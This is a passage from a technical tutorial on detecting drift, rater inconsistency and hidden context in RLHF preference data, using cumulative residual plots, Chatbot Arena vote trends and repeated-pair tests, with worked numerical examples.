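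Several of these causes often occur at once, as they did while Anthropic was collecting the HH-RLHF data. A graph of the mean residual by month can't separate them, so the analysis also needs comparisons that hold some of them fixed.

### Four causes and four comparisons

| What changed | Comparison | Sign of this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The raters' own judgement | Each rater's later choices with the same rater's earlier ones | A trend within raters |
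| The pool of raters | First choices of raters who arrived at different dates | Later arrivals differ from the start |
| The instructions | Choices just before and just after the dated change | A jump on that date |
| The prompts or answers | Stored pairs that raters judge again in every period | Drift on new pairs but not on stored ones |

In the earlier pool of cautious and bold raters, changing the mix from 70/30 to 50/50 moved the mean residual from 0 to −0.14, although nobody's taste changed. A regression of the residuals on the date, with a separate intercept for each rater, would give a slope of zero because it compares each rater only with themselves. The first choices of successive groups of new raters would show the shift. First choices are useful because the work hasn't yet had time to affect the rater.

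A trend within raters may come from new instructions or harder prompts rather than a change in their judgement. Using stored pairs rules out harder prompts. The model's predicted probability for a stored pair stays the same, so any change in its residuals comes from the raters' choices. If the same raters choose differently on the same pairs, and their instructions didn't change between the two dates, the most likely explanation is that their judgement changed.

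*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked for changes within a single session in CIFAR-10H, for which 2,571 crowd workers sorted small photographs into ten categories. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half of their session than in the first. Each worker labelled about 200 images, so the difference between halves has a standard error of about 3 points for a worker of average accuracy. If all 2,571 workers had average accuracy, chance would produce a fall that large in about two of them, and in a few more if some were less accurate to begin with, so most of the 18 probably did get worse. Photographs have right answers, so a fall in accuracy suggests fatigue or carelessness, but a rater who starts to disagree with a reward model could just as easily have changed their preferences.

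### Plotting residuals in time order

A cumulative plot shows when a change began without requiring anyone to divide the data into months. Put the choices in time order, add up the standardised residuals one at a time, and plot the running total against the number of choices so far:

S_k = z_1 + z_2 + … + z_k

Here z_j is the standardised residual of the j-th choice. The answers in each pair need to be labelled A and B by a rule that doesn't depend on the choices, such as calling the longer answer A.

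Tygert (2020), in *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values*, developed this kind of graph for predictions sorted by probability, using raw residuals. The slope of any stretch of his graph is the average miscalibration over that stretch. The height at which the stretch begins doesn't matter, because it only reflects what came before. In time order, the slope is the mean standardised residual for that period:

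- A level stretch means that the model fits during that period.
- A straight slope from beginning to end is a constant mismatch and not a sign of drift.
- A sharp bend means that something changed at about that time, such as the instructions.
- A gradual curve suggests slow change, such as a growing taste for long answers.

Suppose a rater makes 400 choices, and the model predicts 0.5 for every pair. The rater picks the longer answer half the time in the first 200 choices and 65% of the time in the next 200. Each standardised residual is +1 if the rater picks the longer answer and −1 otherwise. On average, the running total of the residuals stays level for the first half and then climbs by 0.3 per choice, ending at +60. If the model were right throughout, the final total would have a standard deviation of √400, or 20.

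An end point three standard deviations from zero shows that the model doesn't fit, but not that anything changed, since a constant preference for length could also produce it. The test for a bend uses the largest vertical distance between the plot and a straight line joining its two ends, divided by √n. When the residuals are independent and have a constant mean, this value exceeds about 1.36 in only 5% of long series. In the example, the line has reached 30 at the halfway point while the plot is still near zero, so the value is about 30/20, or 1.5. A change of 15 percentage points is therefore only just detectable in 400 choices.

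Tygert warns that random walks can look as though they are drifting when they aren't, and recommends trusting only long, steep stretches. He draws a triangle at the origin to show how far the graph might move by chance alone. With standardised residuals, a single choice against a prediction of 0.99 moves the total by almost 10, which can look like a bend. Raw residuals avoid this. Shuffling the order of a rater's residuals many times, much as Gee and colleagues shuffled chess results, also helps by showing how often a shuffled series bends as much as the real one.

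*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (2022) summarises the probability-sorted graph by its greatest distance from zero and by its range from lowest to highest point. The range is the quantity D that Guy and colleagues use for subgroups.

*Modelling rankings in R* (2018) describes a formal version of the test for a bend. The method orders the rankings' contributions to the slope of the log-likelihood by a covariate and tests whether the contributions shift. If they do, it splits the data where the split most improves the fit. For a Bradley–Terry model, each choice's contribution to a feature's slope is the residual times the feature difference, so with date as the covariate, the method looks for a bend in a cumulative plot of those products. The products sum to zero over the training data, so the plot starts and ends at zero.

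It helps to draw each rater's plot against both the calendar date and the number of choices the rater has made. If many raters' plots bend on the same date, they probably share a cause, such as new instructions. If the plots bend after about the same number of choices, whatever the date, fatigue or experience is more likely.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) gives a small example of a rater's labels changing between batches. Two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of them called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so a cumulative plot would bend where the batches meet. The items came in random order, so a change in the material is unlikely to explain the difference. But the researchers had analysed the first batch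 before the second began, and they consider whether that could have influenced the labels.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a person writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models, and votes for A, B, a tie, or "both are bad". Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used the site's public log to test whether people had become harder to please. They kept only models with fixed versions, meaning dated snapshots from the vendor or models with public weights. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 model pairs between May 2023 and August 2024.

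They fitted a regression with a separate intercept for each pair of models and a common monthly trend. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), against an average of 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across the whole site, the share of votes that were "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the models improved so much that a typical model from the last month would be expected to score 78% against a typical model from the first. Raters became harsher as answers improved, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The change in raters was visible only in the votes on models that had stayed the same.

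Chen and colleagues tested all four causes of drift:

| Comparison | Change in "both are bad", points per month | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all votes | +1.71 | 0.18 |
| Same rater over at least a month | +1.90 | 0.13 |
| Same rater, same pair of models | +2.30 | 0.68 |
| Raters' first recorded votes, by date of arrival | +1.25 | 0.13 |
| Between one change to the voting page and the next | +1.03 | 0.31 |
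| Easy English prompts with a single reply | +1.30 | 0.17 |
| Prompts that recur often | +1.61 | 0.96 |

Raters grew harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from the start than earlier ones had been. The log identifies raters by network address, so what appears to be one rater may sometimes be several people in the same household or office.

Arena had no dated changes of instructions, but its developers edited the voting page 56 times, including eleven major edits. Chen and colleagues estimated the jump in "both are bad" votes at each major edit and at 36 placebo dates without one. The jumps averaged 1.6 points in both cases. At the placebo dates, 14% of the jumps were significant at the 5% level, nearly three times the share expected by chance. Anyone who tests a single rule change without placebo dates could therefore easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new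 rules.

The evidence is weakest on prompts, because they weren't fixed as the models were, and the log doesn't contain their text. Controlling for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation lowered the trend only slightly, to 1.57 points a month. The most direct check uses prompts that recur often, but its standard error is so large that the result is compatible with no trend, and even those prompts don't hold the mix of questions fixed. Vendors can also serve an unchanged model with different settings. For pairs of models whose answers had stayed about the same length, the trend was 1.16 points a month. Stored pairs of answers would have settled whether changes in prompts or settings explain the trend, and Chen and colleagues recommend them as a stricter test.

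### Why a Bradley–Terry check would miss it

The extra "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, meaning votes for A or B, while ties hardly changed. Chen and colleagues then looked at decisive votes on pairs in which one model was clearly stronger. The stronger model won 66.5% of these votes between January and August 2024, with a monthly trend of 0.00 points (standard error 0.13). Based on the 95% interval, its win rate changed by at most 1.9 points in either direction over those months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

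A check on a Bradley–Terry model normally uses only the decisive votes and drops the rest. On these data, with each pair oriented towards the stronger model, such a check would have shown no drift in 2024, because the change was in the dropped votes.

This follows from the formula. Chen and colleagues model a rater who presses "both are bad" when even the better answer falls below some acceptable standard. Raising the standard has the same effect as subtracting an equal amount from the quality of both answers, which leaves the difference r_A − r_B alone. A Bradley–Terry model has no parameter for how good an answer must be, so its residuals can't show that the requirement has risen. (A higher standard also changes which comparisons end in a decisive vote. The stronger model's share stays level only if the ones that drop out resemble the ones that remain.)

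Counting "both are bad" as half a win for each side, like a tie, would have made a reward model look increasingly overconfident in 2024, even though raters who chose an answer favoured the stronger model as often as before. The share of decisive votes fell by 1.96 points a month, which would have lowered the stronger model's average score by about 2.4 points over the period.

The flat trend doesn't rule out every change in relative taste. Raters could have come to prefer shorter answers, and the effect on the share would cancel out if the stronger model wrote the shorter answer about half the time. The share was also less steady in 2023, when it fell as much as 9.4 points below its starting level, but the data from that period cover few votes and a small set of early models.

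Developers can detect this kind of drift only if they keep the rejected pairs and track their share over time on unchanged material. They can then correct for it, because the drift was largely common to all models. Among the eighteen models with enough votes, the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's own pairs rose by an average of 1.40 points a month, and the rise was significant for seventeen of them. After Chen and colleagues subtracted monthly effects estimated only from other models' pairs, the average fell to 0.19.

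They suggest that raters' standards rise as AI in general improves, which would explain why new raters start out harsher. But the average quality of the models on Arena rose almost linearly over time (a correlation of 0.99), so the data can't separate the effect of this progress from that of anything else that grew steadily over those months.

### Changed taste or random inconsistency

A rater who gives different answers to the same pair may have changed their mind, or may never have had a firm preference. Repeating the pair on the same day and again on a later day helps show which.

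Suppose a rater chooses A with probability q₁ on the first day and q₂ on the second, and each choice is independent. Two answers on the same day differ with probability 2q(1 − q). Answers on different days differ with probability

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

The rate of changed answers between two days, minus the average of the two same-day rates, is (q₁ − q₂)², where q₁ and q₂ are the underlying probabilities on each day. Random inconsistency alone therefore gives the same rate at any interval, and only a change in the underlying probability raises the between-day rate above the same-day average.

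If the probability q that a rater picks a given response stays at 0.8, 32% of repeated answers differ, however long the gap. If q falls from 0.8 on one day to 0.6 on another, an average of 40% of same-day repeats differ, compared with 44% of repeats across the two days. It would take about 1,200 repeats of each kind for this four-point difference to reach two standard errors.

The direction of the changes is far more informative. In the second case, the rater switches from A to B on 32% of the repeats and from B to A on only 12%, whereas random inconsistency would produce equal numbers of each. About 40 repeats are enough to detect this imbalance. The test works only if A and B are assigned according to the feature whose appeal changed, such as by calling the longer answer A in every pair. In the study of antithesis, one person's repeated labels changed to "annoying" three times and away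 from it four times, showing no sign of a trend.

Repeating comparisons only on a later day can't separate random variation in people's choices from real changes of mind. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the ten participants preferred the same answer again after three days in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That figure would result if participants had a fixed 0.8 probability of preferring one of the two answers in every pair, but also from many combinations of firmer preferences and real changes of mind. Same-day repeats can mislead too, because people may remember their first choice and repeat it, which would make the later changes look more meaningful than they are.

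### Who should get the kidney?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of repeat. Participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and the researchers repeated six of them twice in every session, shuffling the order of the facts and the side of the screen on which each patient appeared. The analysis covers the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about two days apart on average.

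Depending on the comparison, participants departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time. This measure gives lower numbers than counting how often two answers to the same pair differ. Someone who chooses A with probability 0.9 departs from their usual answer about 10% of the time, but gives two different answers to a repeated pair 18% of the time. The measure also pools repeats from the same session with repeats from different sessions, so it doesn't alone separate inconsistency from change over time.

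Answers were less stable for hard comparisons, meaning those in which a Bradley–Terry model of the participant's other choices gave the two patients similar scores. Keswani and colleagues take this as a sign that the instability isn't just random noise. But someone with fixed preferences would show the same pattern if they chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which makes choices least predictable when the scores are close.

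Their second measure is better evidence of change. They fitted a separate model to each participant's choices in each session and compared the models' predictions on random pairs of patients. Each model was fitted to only 60 choices, so two of them would disagree somewhat even if the person hadn't changed. But that noise should be about the same at any interval, and agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

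Keswani and colleagues divided the participants near the median of each measure:

| | Session models stable | Session models unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers stable | 147 people | 49 people |
| Repeated answers unstable | 55 people | 153 people |

Bradley–Terry neural networks trained on individual participants had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was 5 points for a single language model trained on everyone's choices, but that model made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

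Higher error rates don't require a change of taste, since nobody can reliably predict choices that are partly random. But for the people who were unstable on both measures, models trained on one session became less accurate as more comparisons passed, significantly so in three of four tests. Constant randomness wouldn't cause this decline, although growing carelessness might.

Even the most stable participants changed, relying increasingly on the fact that mattered most to them. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues concede that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, although a developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from those that reflect clearer beliefs.

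Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend repeating items to find "non-attitudes", answers people give without having an opinion. However, dropping inconsistent raters can change the results. When they removed the most inconsistent people from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also point out that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency test, even if the developer meant something else.

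Some differences between raters clearly do last, as the time-ordered test of the personal rating scales in *PEBS* showed.

### When raters drift together

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same upsetting material may all change in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose the untested hypothesis that prolonged stress leads raters to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. Their evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderation, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence from people who compare chatbot answers.

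In their model, a fraction f of choices comes from raters under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ. The average probability then rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, it rises by 0.03, for example from 0.50 to 0.53. Adding more raters doesn't average out this shift.

Shared conditions also make the shift harder to measure. Survey statisticians use the design effect to describe how much correlation within groups inflates the variance of an average:

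design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

Here n is the number of raters in each group, with one choice per rater, and ρ is the correlation between the choices of two raters in the same group. For n = 200 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so a thousand raters in five such groups provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured ρ for preference data, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose 0.1 only as an illustration.

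Suppose those thousand raters have a mean residual of +0.03 on pairs with a predicted probability of 0.5. If their choices were independent, the standard error would be 0.016 and the residual would be nearly two standard errors from zero. The design effect multiplies the standard error by √20.9, or about 4.6, to 0.072. A shift of the size in their example would then be indistinguishable from chance. Recruiting from more groups would help, but recruiting more people into the same five would hardly help, because at this correlation five groups can never provide more information than 50 independent raters.

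In the Arena data, the standard error of the monthly trend was 0.07 when Chen and colleagues allowed for correlation only among votes on the same pair of models. It rose to 0.18 when they allowed for shocks common to all votes in the same week. Such shocks can also distort cumulative plots that combine many raters. The √n allowance for chance assumes independent residuals, so a bad week that affects everyone can produce a bend that looks like a real change. Shuffling whole weeks instead of single choices gives a more realistic estimate of how much the plot can bend by chance.

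Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that drift would support their hypothesis if it persisted after controlling for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions, and if it followed raters' recent exposure to distressing prompts. Finding no drift within sessions would weaken the hypothesis. Testing this requires rater identifiers, timestamps and a record of what each rater had recently read. Public datasets rarely include that record.

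## When miscalibration is evidence of hidden context

A rater, a prompt category or a month can depart from a reward model's predictions for many reasons, and most of them are ordinary faults in the data or the training. An analyst who suspects hidden context has to rule these out. The argument runs as follows:

1. The subgroup's choices on held-out pairs depart from the predicted probabilities.
2. The departure is larger than sampling error.
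3. The subgroup judged pairs comparable to everyone else's.
4. The model is not equally wrong for everyone on those pairs.
5. The departure follows a pattern and isn't mere inconsistency.

Therefore, something absent from the model's input shaped the choices.

The conclusion doesn't name the missing thing. It could be a rater's politics, a rater's instructions or the layout of the screen.

### The departure is real

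The analyst may be testing different probabilities from the ones the model learned. Suppose a developer halves all the rewards before storing them, to keep later training stable. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.8 has a reward difference of 1.39. Halving that difference lowers the probability to 0.67, so raters who choose the favourite 80% of the time, as the trained model predicted, have a mean residual of +0.13. The whole pool then has a calibration slope of 2, and using the original rewards removes the problem. Listing the chosen answer first, or keeping only majority votes, can also make a calibrated model look miscalibrated.

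An analyst searching for unusual raters can easily underestimate sampling error, as the 50 or so false alarms among 1,000 well-fitted raters showed. One remedy is to check the flagged raters' next 50 choices. Those flagged by chance will have an average residual close to zero, whereas raters with a true mean residual of −0.15 would still average −0.15.

### Specialists and hard prompts

A subgroup of raters can also look unusual because of the prompts it was given. Suppose a model gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 on every pair, but raters choose the favourite 90% of the time on easy prompts and 60% of the time on hard ones. Two thirds of the prompts are easy, so general raters, who see the usual mixture, choose the favourite 80% of the time and have a mean residual of zero. A few specialists, hired for their medical training, see only hard prompts. They choose the favourite 60% of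 the time and have a mean residual of −0.20, even though they would choose it as often as the general raters on the same prompts.

With 200 choices, −0.20 is about seven standard errors from zero, so more data won't remove the misleading gap. Matching specialists and general raters on predicted probability won't help either, because the model predicts 0.8 for both easy and hard prompts. The two groups have to judge the same pairs. If general raters also choose the favourite 60% of the time on the hard pairs, the assignment of prompts explains the whole gap. If they choose it 75% of the time, assignment can't explain the remaining 15-point gap. Perhaps the specialists notice a wrong dose in the favourite. In that case, their choices depended on medical knowledge, and the model had no information about which raters had it.

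The cleanest design gives every item to every rater. In DICES-350, a collection of ratings of harmful language, 123 people each rated all 350 items (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025, *Balancing Quality and Variation*). Most preference datasets are too large for that, but partial overlap is still useful. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), each person rated only some of the pairs of answers. The researchers correlated people's ratings on the items they had in common, giving more weight to those who shared more items. The average correlation was 0.69 for ratings of form and 0.45 for ratings of meaning.

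A developer could get the same kind of overlap by adding 50 common pairs to every rater's queue. When raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, they share hardly any pairs, so comparability remains an assumption.

### Everyone may depart from the model

Suppose the specialists and the general raters judge the same pairs, the model predicts that the favourite will be chosen with probability 0.8, and each rater chooses it 65% of the time. Each rater has a mean residual of −0.15, but the raters agree with one another and the model is overconfident. An analyst who examined only one rater might mistake that residual for a sign of unusual taste.

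The check is to subtract the other raters' average residual on the same pair:

(choice − p) − (others' share − p) = choice − others' share

Here the others' share is the proportion of the other raters who chose A. The predicted probability cancels, so errors in the model can't affect the result. In the overconfident case, the difference averages zero, but it would average −0.15 if the others had chosen the favourite 80% of the time. Four other raters per pair are enough to make this practical, since with 50 pairs and choice rates near 0.8 the standard error is 0.063, compared with 0.057 for the ordinary mean residual. Permutation tests use the same idea.

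But the subtraction also removes any hidden context that all the raters share. If a developer trains a model under one set of instructions and then tells every rater to prefer shorter answers, the new instructions will affect everyone's residuals, and the raters will still agree. A departure shared by all the raters therefore can't be used in this argument as evidence of hidden context, but it doesn't rule hidden context out. Comparing choices before and after the change in instructions would be a better test.

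Disagreement among raters can also keep a model from fitting the pooled choices. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot in general represent a mixture of raters who each follow their own Bradley–Terry model. In one of their examples, half the raters give answers A, B and C rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The pool then prefers A to C in 57% of choices and C to B in 48%. Any single set of rewards that matches both rates predicts that A beats B 55% of the time, but the true rate is 50%. A five-point gap could just as easily come from poor training, so by itself it would be weak evidence of disagreement.

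### A careless rater and a dissenting rater

Suppose again that the model gives the response it scores higher a probability of 0.8 on every pair, and that most raters choose that response about 80% of the time. Two raters choose it only 65% of the time.

One rater is careless and guesses on half the pairs, as in the coin-tossing model of Liu and colleagues. This rater chooses the favourite with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65, whatever the pair is about.

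On three quarters of the pairs, the other rater chooses the favourite 80% of the time, like everyone else. On the remaining quarter, where the answers differ mainly in safety, this rater dissents and chooses the favourite only 20% of the time. The rater's overall rate is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

| Mean residual | All pairs | Safety doesn't separate the answers | Safety separates the answers |
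|---|---|---|---|
| Careless rater | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Dissenting rater | −0.15 | 0 | −0.60 |

If each rater makes 200 choices, 50 of them fall in the safety column. The dissenting rater chooses the favourite in about 10 of the 50 instead of the predicted 40, a difference of more than ten standard errors. Choosing at random can't explain this, because it would give a rate near 50%.

Asking the raters to judge some pairs again provides a second check. If each choice is independent, the careless rater gives the same answer twice with probability 0.65² + 0.35² = 0.545. The dissenting rater does so with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 in both columns, the same as a rater who fits the model. About 50 repeated pairs per rater would be just enough to tell the careless rater from the other two.

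Liu and colleagues recommend repeats of this kind because these let raters be judged by their own standards. Checking raters against an expert would count honest disagreement as poor work, and it would also need a lot of data. On three of the four datasets they examined, distinguishing a fully careful rater from a partly careless one would take roughly 100 to 500 choices, even if the expert knew the true probabilities.

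### Carelessness with a pattern

Careless raters don't always answer at random. A rater might read half the pairs and pick the shorter answer in the rest. This rater chooses the favourite 40% of the time when it is the longer answer and 90% of the time when it is the shorter one. If the two cases are equally common, the overall rate is again 65%. Splitting by length gives mean residuals of −0.40 and +0.10, which look like a preference for brevity. Repeated pairs don't help much, since this rater gives the same answer twice 67% of the time, almost as often as the dissenting rater.

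Fleisig and colleagues found something similar in real data. They studied DICES-350, whose creators had marked 19 of the 123 participants as spammers, and a survey of crowdworkers in which 40 of 207 were also marked as spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's. The minority who stood out tended to repeat one answer, so their answers were less random than those of honest participants.

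The same study tested three standard methods of removing bad raters. The methods often removed people who disagreed with the majority and left the spammers in. They worked best when they removed fewer than 5% of participants. When they removed more, the average ratings moved away from those of the honest participants. The study identified spammers using quality checks that may be wrong, but the result is a good reason not to treat a large residual as proof of bad work.

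To find out whether a rater whose choices follow a pattern is paying attention, a developer needs evidence beyond the ordinary comparisons, such as response times or test pairs with an obvious answer. A rater who likes brevity will still reject a short answer that is gibberish, while the rater who skips half the reading will pick it about half the time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical answers to check attention. It also repeated some pairs after a long delay and with the answers in reverse order, which made it harder for raters to pass by remembering a choice or always clicking the same side.

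A pattern of miscalibration may also come from ambiguous pairs, which two people with the same values can read differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) recommends retraining or removing raters who ignored the instructions, but rewriting the instructions when they don't contain enough information to settle the answer.

### How much disagreement lasts

Repeats can also measure lasting disagreement across a pool. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, compare two rates for the same pair. One is the probability that two different raters disagree, and the other is the probability that one rater gives two different answers. They prove that

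disagreement between raters − disagreement within a rater = τ/2

τ is the variance across raters of each rater's average choice on the pair, where choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1. In the 70/30 pool of cautious and bold raters, two different raters disagree 43% of the time, and the same rater, asked twice, gives different answers 22% of the time. In the pool where everyone chooses A with probability 0.69, both rates are 43%, so τ is zero.

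The proof assumes that a rater's two answers are independent given the rater's type. If raters remembered their first answer, some ordinary randomness would look like lasting disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, and they don't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values a developer ought to respect.

### What the choices measure

A choice may not express a preference that existed before the question. Besides non-attitudes, which come from people with no opinion, Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish three kinds of response:

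- A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time.
- A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the task, such as confusing instructions.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's values or tastes, though it may be weak.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for people who had rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once, and found 44 cases in which the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. They suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

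These figures cover only cases that were already inconsistent, so they don't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset. The classification also relies on the researchers' reading of each case, because nobody can directly observe whether a person had an opinion about a greeting.

Inconsistent raters may lean in one direction rather than scatter evenly around the average. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the other half. If something similar happens with pairwise choices, a group without firm views could appear to have permissive preferences. Part of the difference may be a ceiling effect, though, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

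Inattention is unlikely to explain all of these inconsistent answers. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and varied with the wording and subject of the prompt. However, people who pass an easy check could still lose interest later.

### A broad and a narrow definition

Whether any of this counts as hidden context depends on the definition. Siththaranjan and colleagues count every influence missing from the model's input, even random error, which they represent as an unseen random number added to the value a person places on each answer. Yan takes a similarly broad view, listing attention, emotional state, time limits and professional background as possible influences on a judge. On this definition, hidden context includes carelessness, fatigue and whatever was on a person's mind when they formed a preference.

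The narrower definition counts only stable differences in values as hidden context. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction, though it doesn't use that term. It classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and as signal when people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience.

| What shaped the choice | Broad definition | Narrow definition | Sensible response |
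|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting difference in values | Yes | Yes | Model the raters separately, or decide openly how to weigh them |
| Different instructions, or different readings of them | Yes | No | Record or rewrite the instructions |
| Expert knowledge | Yes | No | Send the prompt to people who have it |
| Carelessness or fatigue | Yes | No | Use test pairs and shorter sessions |
| A preference formed on the spot | Yes | Only if it comes out the same way each time | Repeat the question in other words |

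The broad definition makes the argument easier but weakens its conclusion. The careless rater, whose inattention did shape the choices, satisfies the first four premises, so requiring a pattern adds nothing. Under the narrow definition, a pattern is necessary but not sufficient, as the rater who skips half the reading shows. The analyst also needs to find the same pattern on a later day and under different wording, and to ask raters what they thought the instructions meant.

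The narrow definition excludes the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness instructions in HH-RLHF, one of the clearest recorded cases of hidden context, so the broad definition is more useful for diagnosing a reward model. The narrow definition is better for deciding whether to build separate models for different people, because a separate model for someone who was just tired would learn nothing useful.

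A developer also has to decide what role the raters have. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) suggests that raters may extend the designers' judgement to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise some authority as representatives of the public. A residual of −0.60 on safety pairs is an error to correct if the dissenting rater's job is to apply the company's safety policy. But if the rater represents the public, it is a vote, and the developer should not remove it just because it is unusual.

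Instructions often leave the rater's role unclear. OpenAI told the raters for its InstructGPT model to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could reasonably apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. Two raters with identical values could then make different choices, each consistently, which would be hidden context only in the broad sense.

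### Why a clean result isn't proof of absence

A subgroup check can find no miscalibration even when hidden context is strong. The simplest reason is that the dataset doesn't identify which rater made each choice. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, was first released with only the mean of five people's scores. The individual scores came in a later update. Until then, nobody outside the project could have compared one rater with another.

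Without rater identifiers, some explanations for an even split on a pair can't be told apart. The raters may all waver, or they may form two opposed camps. Saravanan and colleagues add a third possibility, that nobody has a preference and people click at random because the page requires a choice. They prove that anonymous forced choices can look identical in all three cases, so for any two of them, a test that uses only such data will be wrong at least half the time in at least one. Repeated judgments from the same raters would reveal opposed camps, and a "no preference" button would let indifferent raters say so.

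Siththaranjan and colleagues can learn a little more from anonymous data by making stronger assumptions. Their distributional models give each answer a range of rewards instead of one number, and r² is the share of the total variation that the text explains. In the version that assumes a normal distribution, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices, 0.77 on the harmlessness choices and 0.53 on both together. The drop suggests that combining the two kinds of data added hidden context. But a second version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the level of r² depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution. Random error also lowers r², just as hidden context does, so a low r² doesn't show that people hold different values.

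When a dataset has only one choice per pair, the analyst can't subtract the other raters' share, even if the dataset names the raters. The analyst therefore can't tell whether a pattern comes from a rater's taste or from a peculiarity of the pairs that rater received. A careful analyst may then dismiss a real difference between raters as a chance result of how the pairs were assigned.

Filtering raters or their judgements can remove this evidence before anyone examines it. According to Coyne, the developers of InstructGPT used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with their own judgements when selecting raters, which would have made the remaining raters look more alike. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 main judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Such exclusions are often justified, but others can check them only if the discarded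 judgements are kept. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two still had both the spammers' answers and several answers per question.

Miscalibration can also go undetected in a small sample. With 50 choices at a predicted probability of 0.8, the mean residual could be zero even if the rater's true rate of choosing the response the model favours is 10 percentage points lower than predicted. Analysts should therefore report the margin of error with the mean residual.

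Finally, a rater's departures from the model's predictions can cancel out. If the dissenting rater instead chose the favourite 95% of the time on ordinary pairs and 35% of the time on the quarter of pairs where safety separates the answers, the overall rate would be 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80, exactly as predicted. The mean residual would be zero, and because the model predicts 0.8 for every pair, the rater's calibration would be perfect too. An analyst would find the mean residual of −0.45 on the safety pairs only by thinking to split the data by safety.

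Repeated pairs can reveal this rater even if nobody has identified the attribute. A rater who had a 0.8 chance of choosing the favourite on every pair would give the same answer twice 68% of the time. This rater does so 81.5% of the time, because their preferences are firmer than the model predicts on ordinary pairs and favour the other response on safety pairs. Remembering the first answer could also produce this excess, so the repeats need to come after a long enough gap. If the excess remains, the developer knows that the predictions are missing something stable and can read the pairs to find out what.
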